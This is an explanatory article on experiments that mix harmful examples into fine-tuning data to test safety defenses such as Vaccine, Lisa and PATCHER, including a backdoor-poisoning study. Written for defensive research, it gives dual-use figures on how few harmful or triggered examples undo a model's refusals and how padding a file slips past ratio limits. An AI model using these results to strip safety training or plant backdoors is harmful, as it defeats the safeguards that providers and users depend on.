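# Harmful-data ratio sweeps in tests of fine-tuning defenses

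## What a harmful-data ratio sweep is and why researchers run one

A harmful-data ratio sweep tests how the share of harmful examples in fine-tuning data affects a language model's safety. Researchers take a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and fine-tune it on a dataset in which a share p of the examples show a model complying with such requests. They then measure how often the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers and how well it does the ordinary task that the rest of the data teaches. They repeat this from the same starting model with increasingly large values of p. Most sweeps test each value with and without a defense (a protective technique) so that readers can compare the two series.

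### Fine-tuning, refusals and hosted training

A language model first acquires its general abilities from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write the objective as minimizing the sum of −log p(a | s, u) over all the examples, where u is the user's message, s is the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the message), a is the target answer, and p( ) is probability, not the harmful share. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the target answers more probable. The formula is the same whether a target answer is good or dangerous.

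Developers use the same procedure to make models safe. In safety training, also called alignment, the examples pair harmful requests with safe answers, often refusals. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) used 2,000 such pairs. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model toward answers people prefer.

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices, called an adaptor, whose product is added to those weights. In the Vaccine experiments, the researchers do the safety training on one adaptor, merge it into the model, and then train a second adaptor on the user's data.

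OpenAI and other companies sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads a file, the company trains a copy of its model on it, and the customer uses the result through an API without holding the weights. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting customers could change was the number of epochs, or complete passes through the file.

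### The threat model

A threat model sets out who the attacker is and what each side controls. In the one that ratio sweeps use, a user uploads n examples, of which a share p is harmful and a share 1 − p is benign. The file therefore holds h = p × n harmful examples. The Vaccine paper's defaults are p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, which puts 100 harmful examples among 900 ordinary ones. (The ratio alone does not fix the dose, since 10% of a longer file is more examples and every extra epoch shows them to the model again.)

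A benign example from that paper's main task asks the model to judge the sentiment of a sentence and reply with one word, positive or negative. The sentence, "i don't mind having my heartstrings pulled, but don't treat me like a fool", comes from SST2, a collection of lines from film reviews. The target answer is "negative".

The harmful examples in many of these studies come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes the dataset as containing harmful questions, such as a request for advice on stealing from an employer, together with answers that supply the advice. An attacker's file could contain the same questions as a safety-training dataset, but with compliant answers instead of refusals.

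According to the survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, the user controls only what goes into the file, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings and may filter or alter the data. The provider also has safety-training examples and, for some defenses, harmful examples for developing the defense. These harmful examples must differ from the ones in the attack, because otherwise the test wouldn't show how the defense handles data the defender doesn't already have. Some papers restrict the provider more tightly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, assume that nobody can separate the harmful examples from the benign ones in the file. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) places the defense before any upload, so the defender sees neither the data nor the value of p.

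The user need not be malicious. Huang and colleagues' survey describes two cases. In one, somebody deliberately plants harmful data, draws harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and uses them to expose the provider to legal liability. In the other, a customer has collected data that contains harmful material and cannot, or does not, clean it. The survey calls the accidental case more common but gives no figures, and it is debatable how closely either case resembles a real customer. The same threat model includes p = 0, which represents an honest customer with a clean file.

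### The two numbers at each ratio

Each run of a sweep produces a harmful score and a fine-tune accuracy.

The harmful score is the percentage of answers to held-out harmful prompts (ones that did not appear in training) that a judge flags as harmful. In the Vaccine paper, the researchers gave the finished model 500 such prompts from BeaverTails and passed its answers to a moderation model, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text. Judges make mistakes, and they differ between papers. Some papers use GPT-4 to rate answers from 1 to 5, and others search the answers for stock refusal phrases. An "attack success rate" is usually a similar percentage, but the "harmfulness score" of Qi and colleagues is an average on the five-point scale. Their "harmfulness rate", the share of answers with the worst rating, is closer to the harmful score.

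Fine-tune accuracy is the model's performance on the benign task that the user wanted it to learn. For SST2, it is the share of test sentences the model labels correctly. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it is the share for which the model gives the right final number. For open-ended writing, researchers instead use a comparison, such as how often a grader prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

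The harmful score and accuracy on the user's task mean little without each other, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. They added random noise to the weights of a model that harmful fine-tuning had already damaged. The harmful score fell as the noise grew, but at the strongest setting accuracy on the user's task had fallen to 0.7%. A model that can no longer do anything also gets a low harmful score.

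### Where the protocol came from

The sweep grew out of two papers published within a day of each other in October 2023, neither of which swept a ratio. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 0, 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. On 200 held-out questions, the share of answers that broke the safety rules was 0%, 93%, 99.5%, 100% and 100%, respectively. With 100 pairs, the model's average over six tests of general ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. The same 100-pair training produced violation rates between 98% and 99.5% in eight models from five organizations.

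Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on smaller numbers of harmful examples (10, 50 or 100) for five epochs. One was the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They tested each on 330 prompts covering 11 prohibited uses. With ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost below 20 cents. Llama 2's rate reached 50% with ten examples and 80% with 50. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 used batches of ten, so it took five weight updates.

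In both papers the whole attack file was harmful (p = 1), and only the count h varied. That design shows how little harmful data an attack needs when nothing dilutes it, but it doesn't cover a customer with a real task whose file is mostly ordinary data.

Qi and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that fine-tuning on benign data could make a model more harmful. One epoch on Alpaca, a standard set of benign instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. The Vaccine paper argues that this effect depends on the model and the dataset. Part of its evidence is questionable because it comes from a model with no safety training. After fine-tuning on SST2's one-word labels, that model answered harmful questions with single useless words, which the judge counted as harmless. Still, the dispute is a good reason for a sweep to include p = 0, because without it researchers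 can't separate the damage done by harmful examples from the damage that any fine-tuning would have done.

The Vaccine paper of February 2024 tested ratios between the extremes. It kept n at 1,000, mixed BeaverTails examples into SST2 at ratios from 0 to 0.2, and reported both numbers for each method at every ratio. The figures below are percentages from the paper's revised version. They are for Llama2-7B without Meta's safety training, which the researchers safety-trained themselves. "Undefended" is that safety-trained model after ordinary fine-tuning, a baseline that papers usually label SFT (supervised fine-tuning). The row of differences is plain subtraction.

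| | p = 0 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, undefended | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Difference | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, undefended | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, Vaccine | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

Later defense papers kept this layout with few changes. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues tested Panacea at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% harmful data. The 2026 papers use a wider range of ratios. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tests five models at ratios from 1% to 9%, with Alpaca as the benign data. *Antibody* (2026) goes from 5% to 25%, *Safety Anchor* (2026) from 5% to 30%, and *GradShield* (2026) from 10% to 90% with n fixed at 1,000. *Beyond Average Safety* (September 2026) still uses the format, testing the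 four-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 model at 5, 10, 25 and 50%.

The practice is common but not universal. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists about thirty defenses with the attacks their inventors tested them against. For five of them (Vaccine, Booster, T-Vaccine, Lisa and Antidote), the entry describes a variable share of harmful data that can be zero, and the survey's lead author co-wrote all five papers. Most of the others were tested on only harmful data or only benign data. Partly for this reason, the survey does not rank defenses by type of attack, and readers comparing two defenses from different papers will often have the same problem.

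### Where defenses act

The rows of a sweep table usually include defenses applied at different times. The survey sorts them into three main stages, and its current version adds an earlier fourth stage, in which developers filter harmful text out of the model's pretraining data.

An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training, before any user's file exists. At each training step, Vaccine, for example, computes the small disturbance to the model's internal representations that would most harm its safe answers, then adjusts the weights so that those answers survive it. This roughly doubles the time per training step, but the provider only has to do this training once for all customers. The drawback, which *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* builds into its threat model, is that the provider has to prepare for a range of p without knowing which value a user's file will have.

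A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's training job. The provider can screen the file for harmful examples, mix safety examples into it, or limit how far the weights may move from their safety-trained values. The provider has to repeat this work for every customer.

With a post-fine-tuning defense, the provider lets the job run and repairs the weights afterwards. Panacea adds a perturbation to the finished weights that makes harmful answers less probable. It fits this category a little loosely, since the algorithm computes the perturbation while the user's job is running and only adds it at the end. Providers could in principle repeat the full safety training after each job. According to the survey, they generally do not because this takes too much computation to do for every request and may undo some of what the customer paid for.

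### What a sweep is meant to find out

A sweep should show how much harmful data it takes to break an undefended model. The Vaccine table does this poorly because the undefended model already has a harmful score of 48.6% with a clean file. Going to 1% harmful data adds 1.2 points, or six answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. The sweep in *Safety Anchor* starts at too high a ratio. Its undefended model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scores 66.5% at 5%, the lowest ratio in the table, and only 70.5% at 30%. The model broke at or below 5%, and without a p = 0 column the table cannot show how much of the damage the harmful examples caused. To find the breaking point, a sweep needs a starting model that mostly refuses, a clean run, and some very low ratios.

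It should also show how much more harmful data a model can tolerate with a defense. One way to see this in a table is to look for similar harmful scores at different ratios. The Vaccine model at 10% harmful data (48.2%) is about as harmful as the undefended model with a clean file (48.6%), and at 20% (56.6%) it is slightly worse than the undefended model at 10% (55.2%). So over the upper part of this range, the defended model reaches a given harmful score at roughly twice the p of the undefended model, or a little less, and this advantage shrinks as p grows. The paper acknowledges the shrinking gap but argues that high ratios matter less, because a provider's ordinary screening would catch them more easily.

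A sweep also shows how much accuracy a defense loses on the user's task. At ratios up to 5%, the Vaccine model loses between 1.6 and 1.8 points of accuracy on the sentiment task, which most customers would accept. Other tradeoffs are harder to judge. *Beyond Average Safety* reports that, on SST2 and a news-classification task, its own method has the lowest harmful score at every ratio but is a few points less accurate than the best competitor. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many customers upload harmful data. For customers who upload none, the loss that matters is the one at p = 0, which several published sweeps don't measure because they start at 5%.

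## Deciding what to hold fixed: share, number of harmful examples, or training steps

Whether Vaccine works at p = 0.1 depends on how many examples are in the customer's file. In the Vaccine paper, with 1,000 examples, the defense lowers the harmful score at that ratio from 55.2 to 48.2. The same research group later compared Vaccine with its own newer defense in *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), using the same base model, sentiment task and ratio, but 5,000 examples. The model scored 52.7 with Vaccine and 51.6 with no defense, so Vaccine didn't help. When the group cut the file to 1,000 examples, still 10% harmful, Vaccine lowered the score from 44.7 to 34.6.

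The ratio alone can't explain why Vaccine works with one file and fails with the other, since both are 10% harmful. The files contain 100 and 500 harmful examples, and training on the longer one takes five times as many steps. Anyone designing a sweep has to decide whether to hold the number of harmful examples or the number of training steps fixed while the ratio changes.

### Count, exposures and updates

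Most experiments pass through the file more than once, so the harmful count, h = p × n, understates how often training shows the model harmful text. The number of harmful exposures includes the repeats:

harmful exposures = epochs × p × n

Training also works in batches. The training program runs a few examples through the model, works out how to change the weights to fit them better, and makes one change before it moves on to the next batch. Each change is a weight update, or step:

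weight updates = epochs × n / batch size

For SST2, the film-review task, both papers train for 20 epochs in batches of five. At p = 0.1, that gives these doses:

| | n = 1,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 100 | 500 |
| Benign examples | 900 | 4,500 |
| Harmful exposures | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight updates | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful examples per batch, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

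Only the average number of harmful examples per batch is the same in both runs. If the program shuffles the file, about 41% of the batches (1 − 0.9⁵) in each run contain at least one harmful example, but the longer run has five times as many batches.

Combining the formulas shows why no sweep can isolate one quantity completely:

harmful exposures = p × batch size × weight updates

With the batch size fixed, any two of the harmful share, the number of harmful examples seen (counting repeats) and the number of training steps determine the third. A researcher who halves the share must double the steps to keep the number of harmful examples seen the same.

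For the same reason, whether share or count appears to matter more depends on whether researchers fix the number of epochs or updates. The number of harmful exposures rises with the count when epochs are fixed, but depends only on the share when updates are fixed. If every run lasts 4,000 updates with batches of five and p = 0.1, the model gets 2,000 harmful exposures regardless of file size. With n = 1,000, it sees 100 harmful examples 20 times each, and with n = 5,000, it sees 500 harmful examples four times each.

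Doses can also differ between rows of one table. The Vaccine paper compares several user tasks at one harmful ratio, but it trains for 50 epochs on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 20 on SST2. The GSM8K file is also longer, at 5,000 examples according to the main text and 4,000 according to an appendix. At any given ratio, the GSM8K run therefore has at least ten times as many harmful exposures and updates. The undefended model scores 68.4 on GSM8K and 52.8 on SST2, and Vaccine's advantage is 3.4 points on GSM8K and 10.0 on SST2. On a news-classification task with the same file size and epochs as SST2, the advantage is 11.0 points. The GSM8K result may therefore be due to the larger dose rather than to mathematics. But the undefended model also reaches 67.8 on an open-ended writing task with only 700 examples, so the kind of benign data probably matters too.

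Repeating harmful examples can do damage even when their number stays the same. In a run from the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended model on 1,000 examples and tracked how well it still fit its safety-training examples. The fit began to worsen after about 1,500 updates, or seven and a half passes through the data. A researcher who had stopped after five passes would probably have reported a safer model from the same data.

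### Three ways to change the ratio

Researchers can change p by replacing benign examples with harmful ones, adding harmful examples to a fixed benign set, or adding benign examples to a fixed harmful set. The table shows one change of each kind to a file of 900 benign and 100 harmful examples, again with 20 epochs and batches of five.

| | New ratio | Benign examples | Harmful examples | Harmful exposures | Weight updates |
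|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting file | 0.1 | 900 | 100 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Replace benign examples | 0.2 | 800 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Add harmful examples | 0.2 | 900 | 225 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Dilute with benign examples | 0.05 | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Most published sweeps keep the dataset size fixed and replace benign examples with harmful ones. Every run then takes the same number of updates and about the same compute, which makes the results easy to compare, but the share and number of harmful examples always change together. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples at harmful ratios of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Without a defense, the harmful scores were 2.2, 16.2, 57.3 and 71.3. The model may have broken because 50% of the data was harmful or because there were 500 harmful examples, and the results are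 consistent with either explanation. The difference matters to a provider whose customers upload 50,000 examples, because 500 is only 1% of that.

Replacing benign examples with harmful ones also removes data that teach the user's task. In the experiment by Ham and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.1% with a clean file to 37.1% at p = 0.5, where half the math problems had been replaced. In the Lisa paper, which fixes n at 5,000, undefended accuracy on SST2 is 95.3% with a clean file, 89.7% at p = 0.9, where 500 benign examples remain, and 20.9% at p = 1, where none do. At high ratios, a drop in accuracy may therefore come from the missing task data rather than the defense. *GradShield* uses n = 1,000 and ratios up to 90%, which leaves as few as 100 benign examples.

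A researcher who instead keeps m benign examples and adds harmful ones needs

h = p × m / (1 − p)

of them to reach ratio p. This keeps the user's task data intact, so it gives a fairer measure of what contamination costs an honest customer. However, the number grows quickly. With 900 benign examples, a ratio of 0.5 takes 900 harmful ones and a ratio of 0.9 takes 8,100. The updates rise from 3,600 for the clean file to 36,000 at p = 0.9, so the most harmful runs are also by far the longest, and a high score could come from either cause.

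Dilution keeps h fixed and adds benign data. If the number of epochs is also fixed, harmful exposures stay constant while the harmful share falls and the number of updates rises. This tests whether an attacker can hide a set of harmful examples in a bigger file. But the extra benign training may have effects of its own. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model complied with more unsafe requests the longer it trained on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset with no deliberately harmful examples. A dilution test therefore needs a clean run at every value of n, because one clean run on the shortest file won't show how much damage the additional benign steps did.

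Some defenses change the mixture. VLGuard, which Huang and colleagues used as a baseline in the Vaccine paper, adds 500 safety examples to a customer's 1,000. If 100 of the customer's examples are harmful, the training set is then 6.7% harmful, and if the run still lasts 20 epochs, it takes 6,000 updates. The simplest convention is to report p for the file the customer uploaded and to state separately how many examples and updates the defense added.

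### The Lisa and Vaccine tables by number of harmful examples

One table in the Lisa paper varies the ratio at n = 5,000, and another varies n at p = 0.1. The table below combines them, sorted by harmful count. All scores are for Llama2-7B on SST2, and the exposures and updates are calculated here from the 20 epochs and the batch size of five.

| Harmful examples | p | n | Harmful exposures | Weight updates | Undefended score | Vaccine score |
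|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 34.6 | 26.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 44.7 | 34.6 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 51.0 | 47.1 |
| 250 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 51.4 | 48.5 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 51.6 | 52.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 52.5 | 53.5 |
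| 1,500 | 0.3 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 53.6 | 53.0 |

Vaccine's score rises with the number of harmful examples. The largest jump, 12.5 points, comes between 100 and 200 examples, and by 400 the defended and undefended models are within a point of each other. The run with 250 harmful examples has half the harmful ratio of the runs on either side of it, but Vaccine's score is the same as at 300. Sorting the runs by ratio would suggest a much lower score.

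The table doesn't prove that the harmful count causes the damage, because total steps rose with n. In the five runs at p = 0.1, the harmful count, the exposures and the updates all grow fivefold. Huang and colleagues attribute Vaccine's weakness to the number of steps, and argue that it fails when the user's task needs long fine-tuning. Their sample-size table fits either explanation equally well.

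The undefended model scored 33.9 before any user fine-tuning and 34.6 after 20,000 updates on purely benign SST2 data. On this task, training steps alone had almost no effect on the score, so the harmful examples were necessary for the damage. Dolly gave a different result, so this doesn't hold for every benign dataset. It is still unclear whether 200 harmful examples do more damage than 100 because there are more of them or because they appear in twice as many updates.

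Small differences in this table, and the order of neighbouring rows, shouldn't carry much weight. Each score comes from 1,000 test prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points when the score is near 50. Variation between runs may be larger. Huang and colleagues report a score of 51.6 for the undefended model at p = 0.1 and n = 5,000 in the ratio table, but 46.2 for the same stated setting in a separate test of data filtering. The drop in Vaccine's advantage from 10.1 points at 100 harmful examples to roughly zero at 500 is big enough to take seriously.

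The choice of n also affects which part of the curve a sweep covers. At n = 5,000, the lowest nonzero ratio in the Lisa paper, 5%, means 250 harmful examples. The undefended score stays between 49.1 and 53.6 from 5% to 100% harmful data, so the sweep misses nearly all of the rise.

The Vaccine paper also has a sample-size table, with the ratio fixed at 5%. As the file grows from 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful count rises from 25 to 125, the undefended score from 49.6 to 61.4, and the Vaccine score from 41.4 to 55.4. Vaccine's 14.0-point increase with a fivefold larger file is almost the same as its 14.4-point increase in the paper's ratio table, where p rises twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2, at n = 1,000.

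The paper's two tables also include two files that have 100 harmful examples each but different ratios. The first column below shows a run with the same ratio as the longer file but half as many harmful examples.

| | p = 0.05, n = 1,000 | p = 0.1, n = 1,000 | p = 0.05, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful exposures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight updates | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
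| Undefended score | 52.6 | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| Vaccine score | 42.8 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

With Vaccine, the scores of the two runs at p = 0.05 are 8.6 points apart, which suggests that the share alone doesn't determine the damage. The two runs with 100 harmful examples are closer, 3.2 points apart with Vaccine and 2.4 without it. With and without Vaccine, the file with more benign data produced a slightly more harmful model. Chance could produce gaps of 3.2 and 2.4 points on 500 test prompts, so they are only weak evidence that the extra benign steps did harm, but they are better evidence that doubling the benign data didn't protect the model.

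Counts of harmful examples transfer between papers no better than ratios do. With 100 harmful examples in a file of 1,000, the undefended model has a harmful score of 55.2 in the Vaccine paper and 44.7 in the Lisa paper. One likely reason is that the Vaccine model had first been safety-trained on 2,000 examples and the Lisa model on 10,000. Ham and colleagues tested this by giving Llama3-8B safety training on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, then fine-tuning each version on files of the same size and harmful ratio. At 100 harmful examples in 1,000, the harmful scores were 48.1, 22.8 and 16.2. At 300, they were 78.2, 61.7 and 57.3. So a claim like "100 examples are enough" holds only for a particular starting model.

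### Evidence from much larger files

The matched pair in the Vaccine paper only doubles the amount of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) varies it by a factor of 100. It studies backdoors, behaviors that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase.

In their largest experiments, they studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Although the 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, 250 documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the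 smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a ratio sweep. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open, safety-trained model from Meta, on a mix of ordinary instruction data, harmful questions with the trigger phrase followed by harmful answers, and an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger followed by refusals. They trained for one epoch in batches of 32 and varied both the number of triggered examples and the amount of ordinary data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-4o judged whether the model complied with harmful questions when the trigger was present. The results are medians over five runs.

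In this experiment, the number of triggered examples largely determined the success rate, and a hundredfold increase in ordinary data made little difference. Because training lasted one epoch, that increase also raised the total number of updates about a hundredfold, from roughly 31 to roughly 3,100. The effect of the number of triggered examples can therefore be separated from the effect of total training steps, which isn't possible with the Lisa tables.

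Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that fitted the Llama results. The one they selected is

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^h)

where h is the number of triggered examples. As h grows, 0.86^h shrinks toward zero, and n has less and less influence on the result. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 triggered examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same data. This one also can't exceed 86%, although one of their models, which they trained on 100 triggered examples out of 1,000, complied 96% of the time. It is best to treat it as a description of how little n matters within the range they tested.

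They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The count again mattered most, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed more triggered examples than Llama, and they couldn't tell why because OpenAI doesn't publish its training method. They tested a second backdoor, which made GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German, with files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three files, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 triggered examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest file and 0.09% of the largest.

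The number of harmful examples an attack needs depends on other training settings. Using a file of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to 16 times its lowest setting. The number of triggered examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Data order also mattered. When all the triggered examples came first, enough clean training afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. When they came last, the attack succeeded with 100 but not with 20, although 20 could work in a shuffled file. A sweep that varies the count or the share should therefore shuffle every file and keep the learning rate and its schedule fixed.

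Batch size is a less obvious setting to control. In a separate experiment that continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model, attacks needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed them densely into each batch. They suggest that an attack needs a certain number of updates that include poisoned data, but leave this for further study. If this also holds for harmful fine-tuning, batch size changes the effective amount of harmful training even when the harmful share, the number of harmful examples and the total exposures to them stay the same. For example, with 1,000 examples, 20 epochs and p = 0.1, batches of five give about 1,640 updates that include at least one harmful example, while batches of 32 give about 600.

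How far this carries over to ratio sweeps is uncertain, because Souly and colleagues measured a triggered backdoor, whereas the harmful score in a ratio sweep measures whether the model still refuses ordinary harmful questions. Their fine-tuned models kept refusing harmful questions when the trigger was absent. They learned this from refusals in the training file, which an attacker in a ratio sweep would not include. Ordinary benign data never contain the trigger phrase, so even a large amount gives the model little reason to unlearn the backdoor. The same data might weaken or preserve general refusals, depending on their content. Souly and colleagues also trained for only one epoch, so 100 triggered examples meant 100 exposures, while the Vaccine paper's 100 harmful examples mean 2,000.

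Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the success of a different kind of poisoning attack depended on the percentage of poisoned data, not the absolute number of examples. For harmful fine-tuning, the matched pair in the Vaccine paper suggests that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, but it covers only one base model, one task and two file sizes. To know which quantity matters for a particular model and defense, a researcher will have to test it.

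### Which design answers which question

The test takes three sets of runs. All of the sets below use batches of five, and they have the same harmful exposures.

| | n | Epochs | Ratios | Harmful examples | Harmful exposures | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short file | 1,000 | 20 | 5, 10, 20% | 50, 100, 200 | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Long file, same count | 5,000 | 20 | 1, 2, 4% | 50, 100, 200 | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 | 20,000 |
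| Long file, fewer epochs | 5,000 | 4 | 5, 10, 20% | 250, 500, 1,000 | 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 | 4,000 |

Comparing the short file with the long file that has the same count shows the effect of dilution. If the scores match, the lower harmful share gives no protection. Comparing the short file with the long file trained for fewer epochs shows whether 500 different harmful examples do more damage than 100 examples shown five times as often, since the ratio, exposures and updates are equal. Each set also needs a clean run, which makes 12 runs and 112,000 updates for each method. Huang and colleagues measured about 116 seconds for 1,000 updates of ordinary fine-tuning on one H100, a data-center graphics processor. At that speed, the undefended model would take a little over three and a half hours, not counting the time to generate and judge the answers.

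Researchers who can run only one design should choose it based on the question they want to answer. Replacing benign examples at a fixed n is the right choice for ranking defenses, because every method receives the same file and the user's training run stays the same length. The ranking holds for that file size, so to claim that a defense withstands 10% harmful data in general, a researcher has to repeat the sweep at a second n, preferably several times larger, and report the harmful count beside each ratio.

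Adding harmful examples to a fixed benign set shows how much contamination of a customer's data changes the model they get back. The runs get longer as the ratio rises, so this design works best at low ratios. Up to p = 0.1, the extra updates lengthen the run by at most about 11%.

Dilution tests whether a provider could keep the model safe by limiting the harmful share of an upload. The researcher fixes a number of harmful examples that breaks the undefended model and adds benign data until the ratio falls below the limit. If the model still breaks, an attacker can get around the limit by padding the file, and the provider needs to limit the number of harmful examples instead.

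## Building the mixtures: which harmful examples and which ratios

The choice of harmful examples can matter as much as the choice of defense. *GradShield* reports fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 harmful examples. With the same benign data and training settings, the attack success rate was 98% when the harmful examples came from one dataset and 16% when they came from another.

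### One dataset in several roles

A sweep needs harmful questions for the safety training, the attack file and the final test, and it also needs a judge. Some defenses also train on harmful examples of their own.

In many papers, the safety-training data, the harmful examples in the attack file and the judge all come from the BeaverTails project. Huang and colleagues did this in their survey's demonstration experiment, using one of the project's moderation models as the judge. They chose the dataset because it has high-quality pairs of harmful questions and safe answers. Using it also makes results easier to compare with earlier papers.

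The drawback is that the same question can end up in more than one role. *Antibody* reports that the sets for safety training, attack and testing overlapped in data used by earlier papers, including the one on Booster, an alignment-stage defense. It credits a 2025 paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues with pointing out the problem.

Overlap can bias a sweep in either direction:

- If test questions also appear in the safety training, the model may refuse them because it has memorized the refusals, and its harmful score will be too low.
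- If test questions appear in the attack file, the model may have memorized the harmful answers, and the score will be too high. This error probably grows with the number of harmful examples, so it would also make the curve steeper.
- If a defense trains on the same harmful examples that the attack later uses, it will look stronger than it would against new ones.

To avoid this, *Antibody* uses three sets with no examples in common: 4,972 examples for safety training, 4,986 for the attack and 699 questions for the test. A check for overlap should compare the questions as well as the question-and-answer pairs, because two pairs can have the same question and different answers.

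*Antibody* uses separate examples for defense and attack, which satisfies the survey's rule that the defender's harmful data must differ from the attacker's. But all three of its sets come from BeaverTails, which sorts its questions into 14 categories of harm, so the attack file contains the same kinds of questions and the same style of answer as the defender's data. This could inflate Antibody's results more than those of Vaccine and ordinary safety training, because Antibody trains on harmful answers to all 4,972 of its safety-training questions, while the other two use no harmful answers.

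Testing a defense on harmful data from the source it was built with still has some value. Providers and attackers can download the same public harmful datasets, so some real attacks would resemble data the provider already has. But the attacker chooses the data, so a claim that a defense works against harmful fine-tuning in general needs at least one attack that uses data from a different source.

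### Harmful examples from another source

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes such a test and introduces PATCHER, an alignment-stage defense. PATCHER repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, records the resulting weight changes, and trains the model to give safe answers even with those changes added.

The researchers developed PATCHER with harmful examples from BeaverTails, then attacked it with examples from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF (a later dataset with the same lead author) and Toxic-DPO (published by the Hugging Face account "unalignment"). Their default attack file has 200 harmful examples and 800 GSM8K problems, and they trained every weight of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 2,000 steps.

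They then tested the models on prompts from BeaverTails, AdvBench (a standard set of harmful requests) and HEx-PHI (the benchmark that Qi and colleagues built around prohibited uses). Each cell below gives the attack success rate of the undefended model, then the rate with PATCHER, both averaged over five runs.

| Attack data | BeaverTails prompts | AdvBench prompts | HEx-PHI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
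| BeaverTails | 38.8, 18.1 | 56.0, 18.2 | 58.6, 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 29.8, 18.8 | 70.4, 37.1 | 66.6, 47.8 |
| Toxic-DPO | 25.2, 15.7 | 76.1, 71.4 | 71.1, 57.3 |

PATCHER's advantage on AdvBench prompts is 37.8 points when the attack uses BeaverTails data and 4.7 points when it uses Toxic-DPO data. A paper that tested only BeaverTails attacks would have reported the 37.8-point advantage. PATCHER keeps some advantage in all nine cells, so part of what it learned from BeaverTails carries over.

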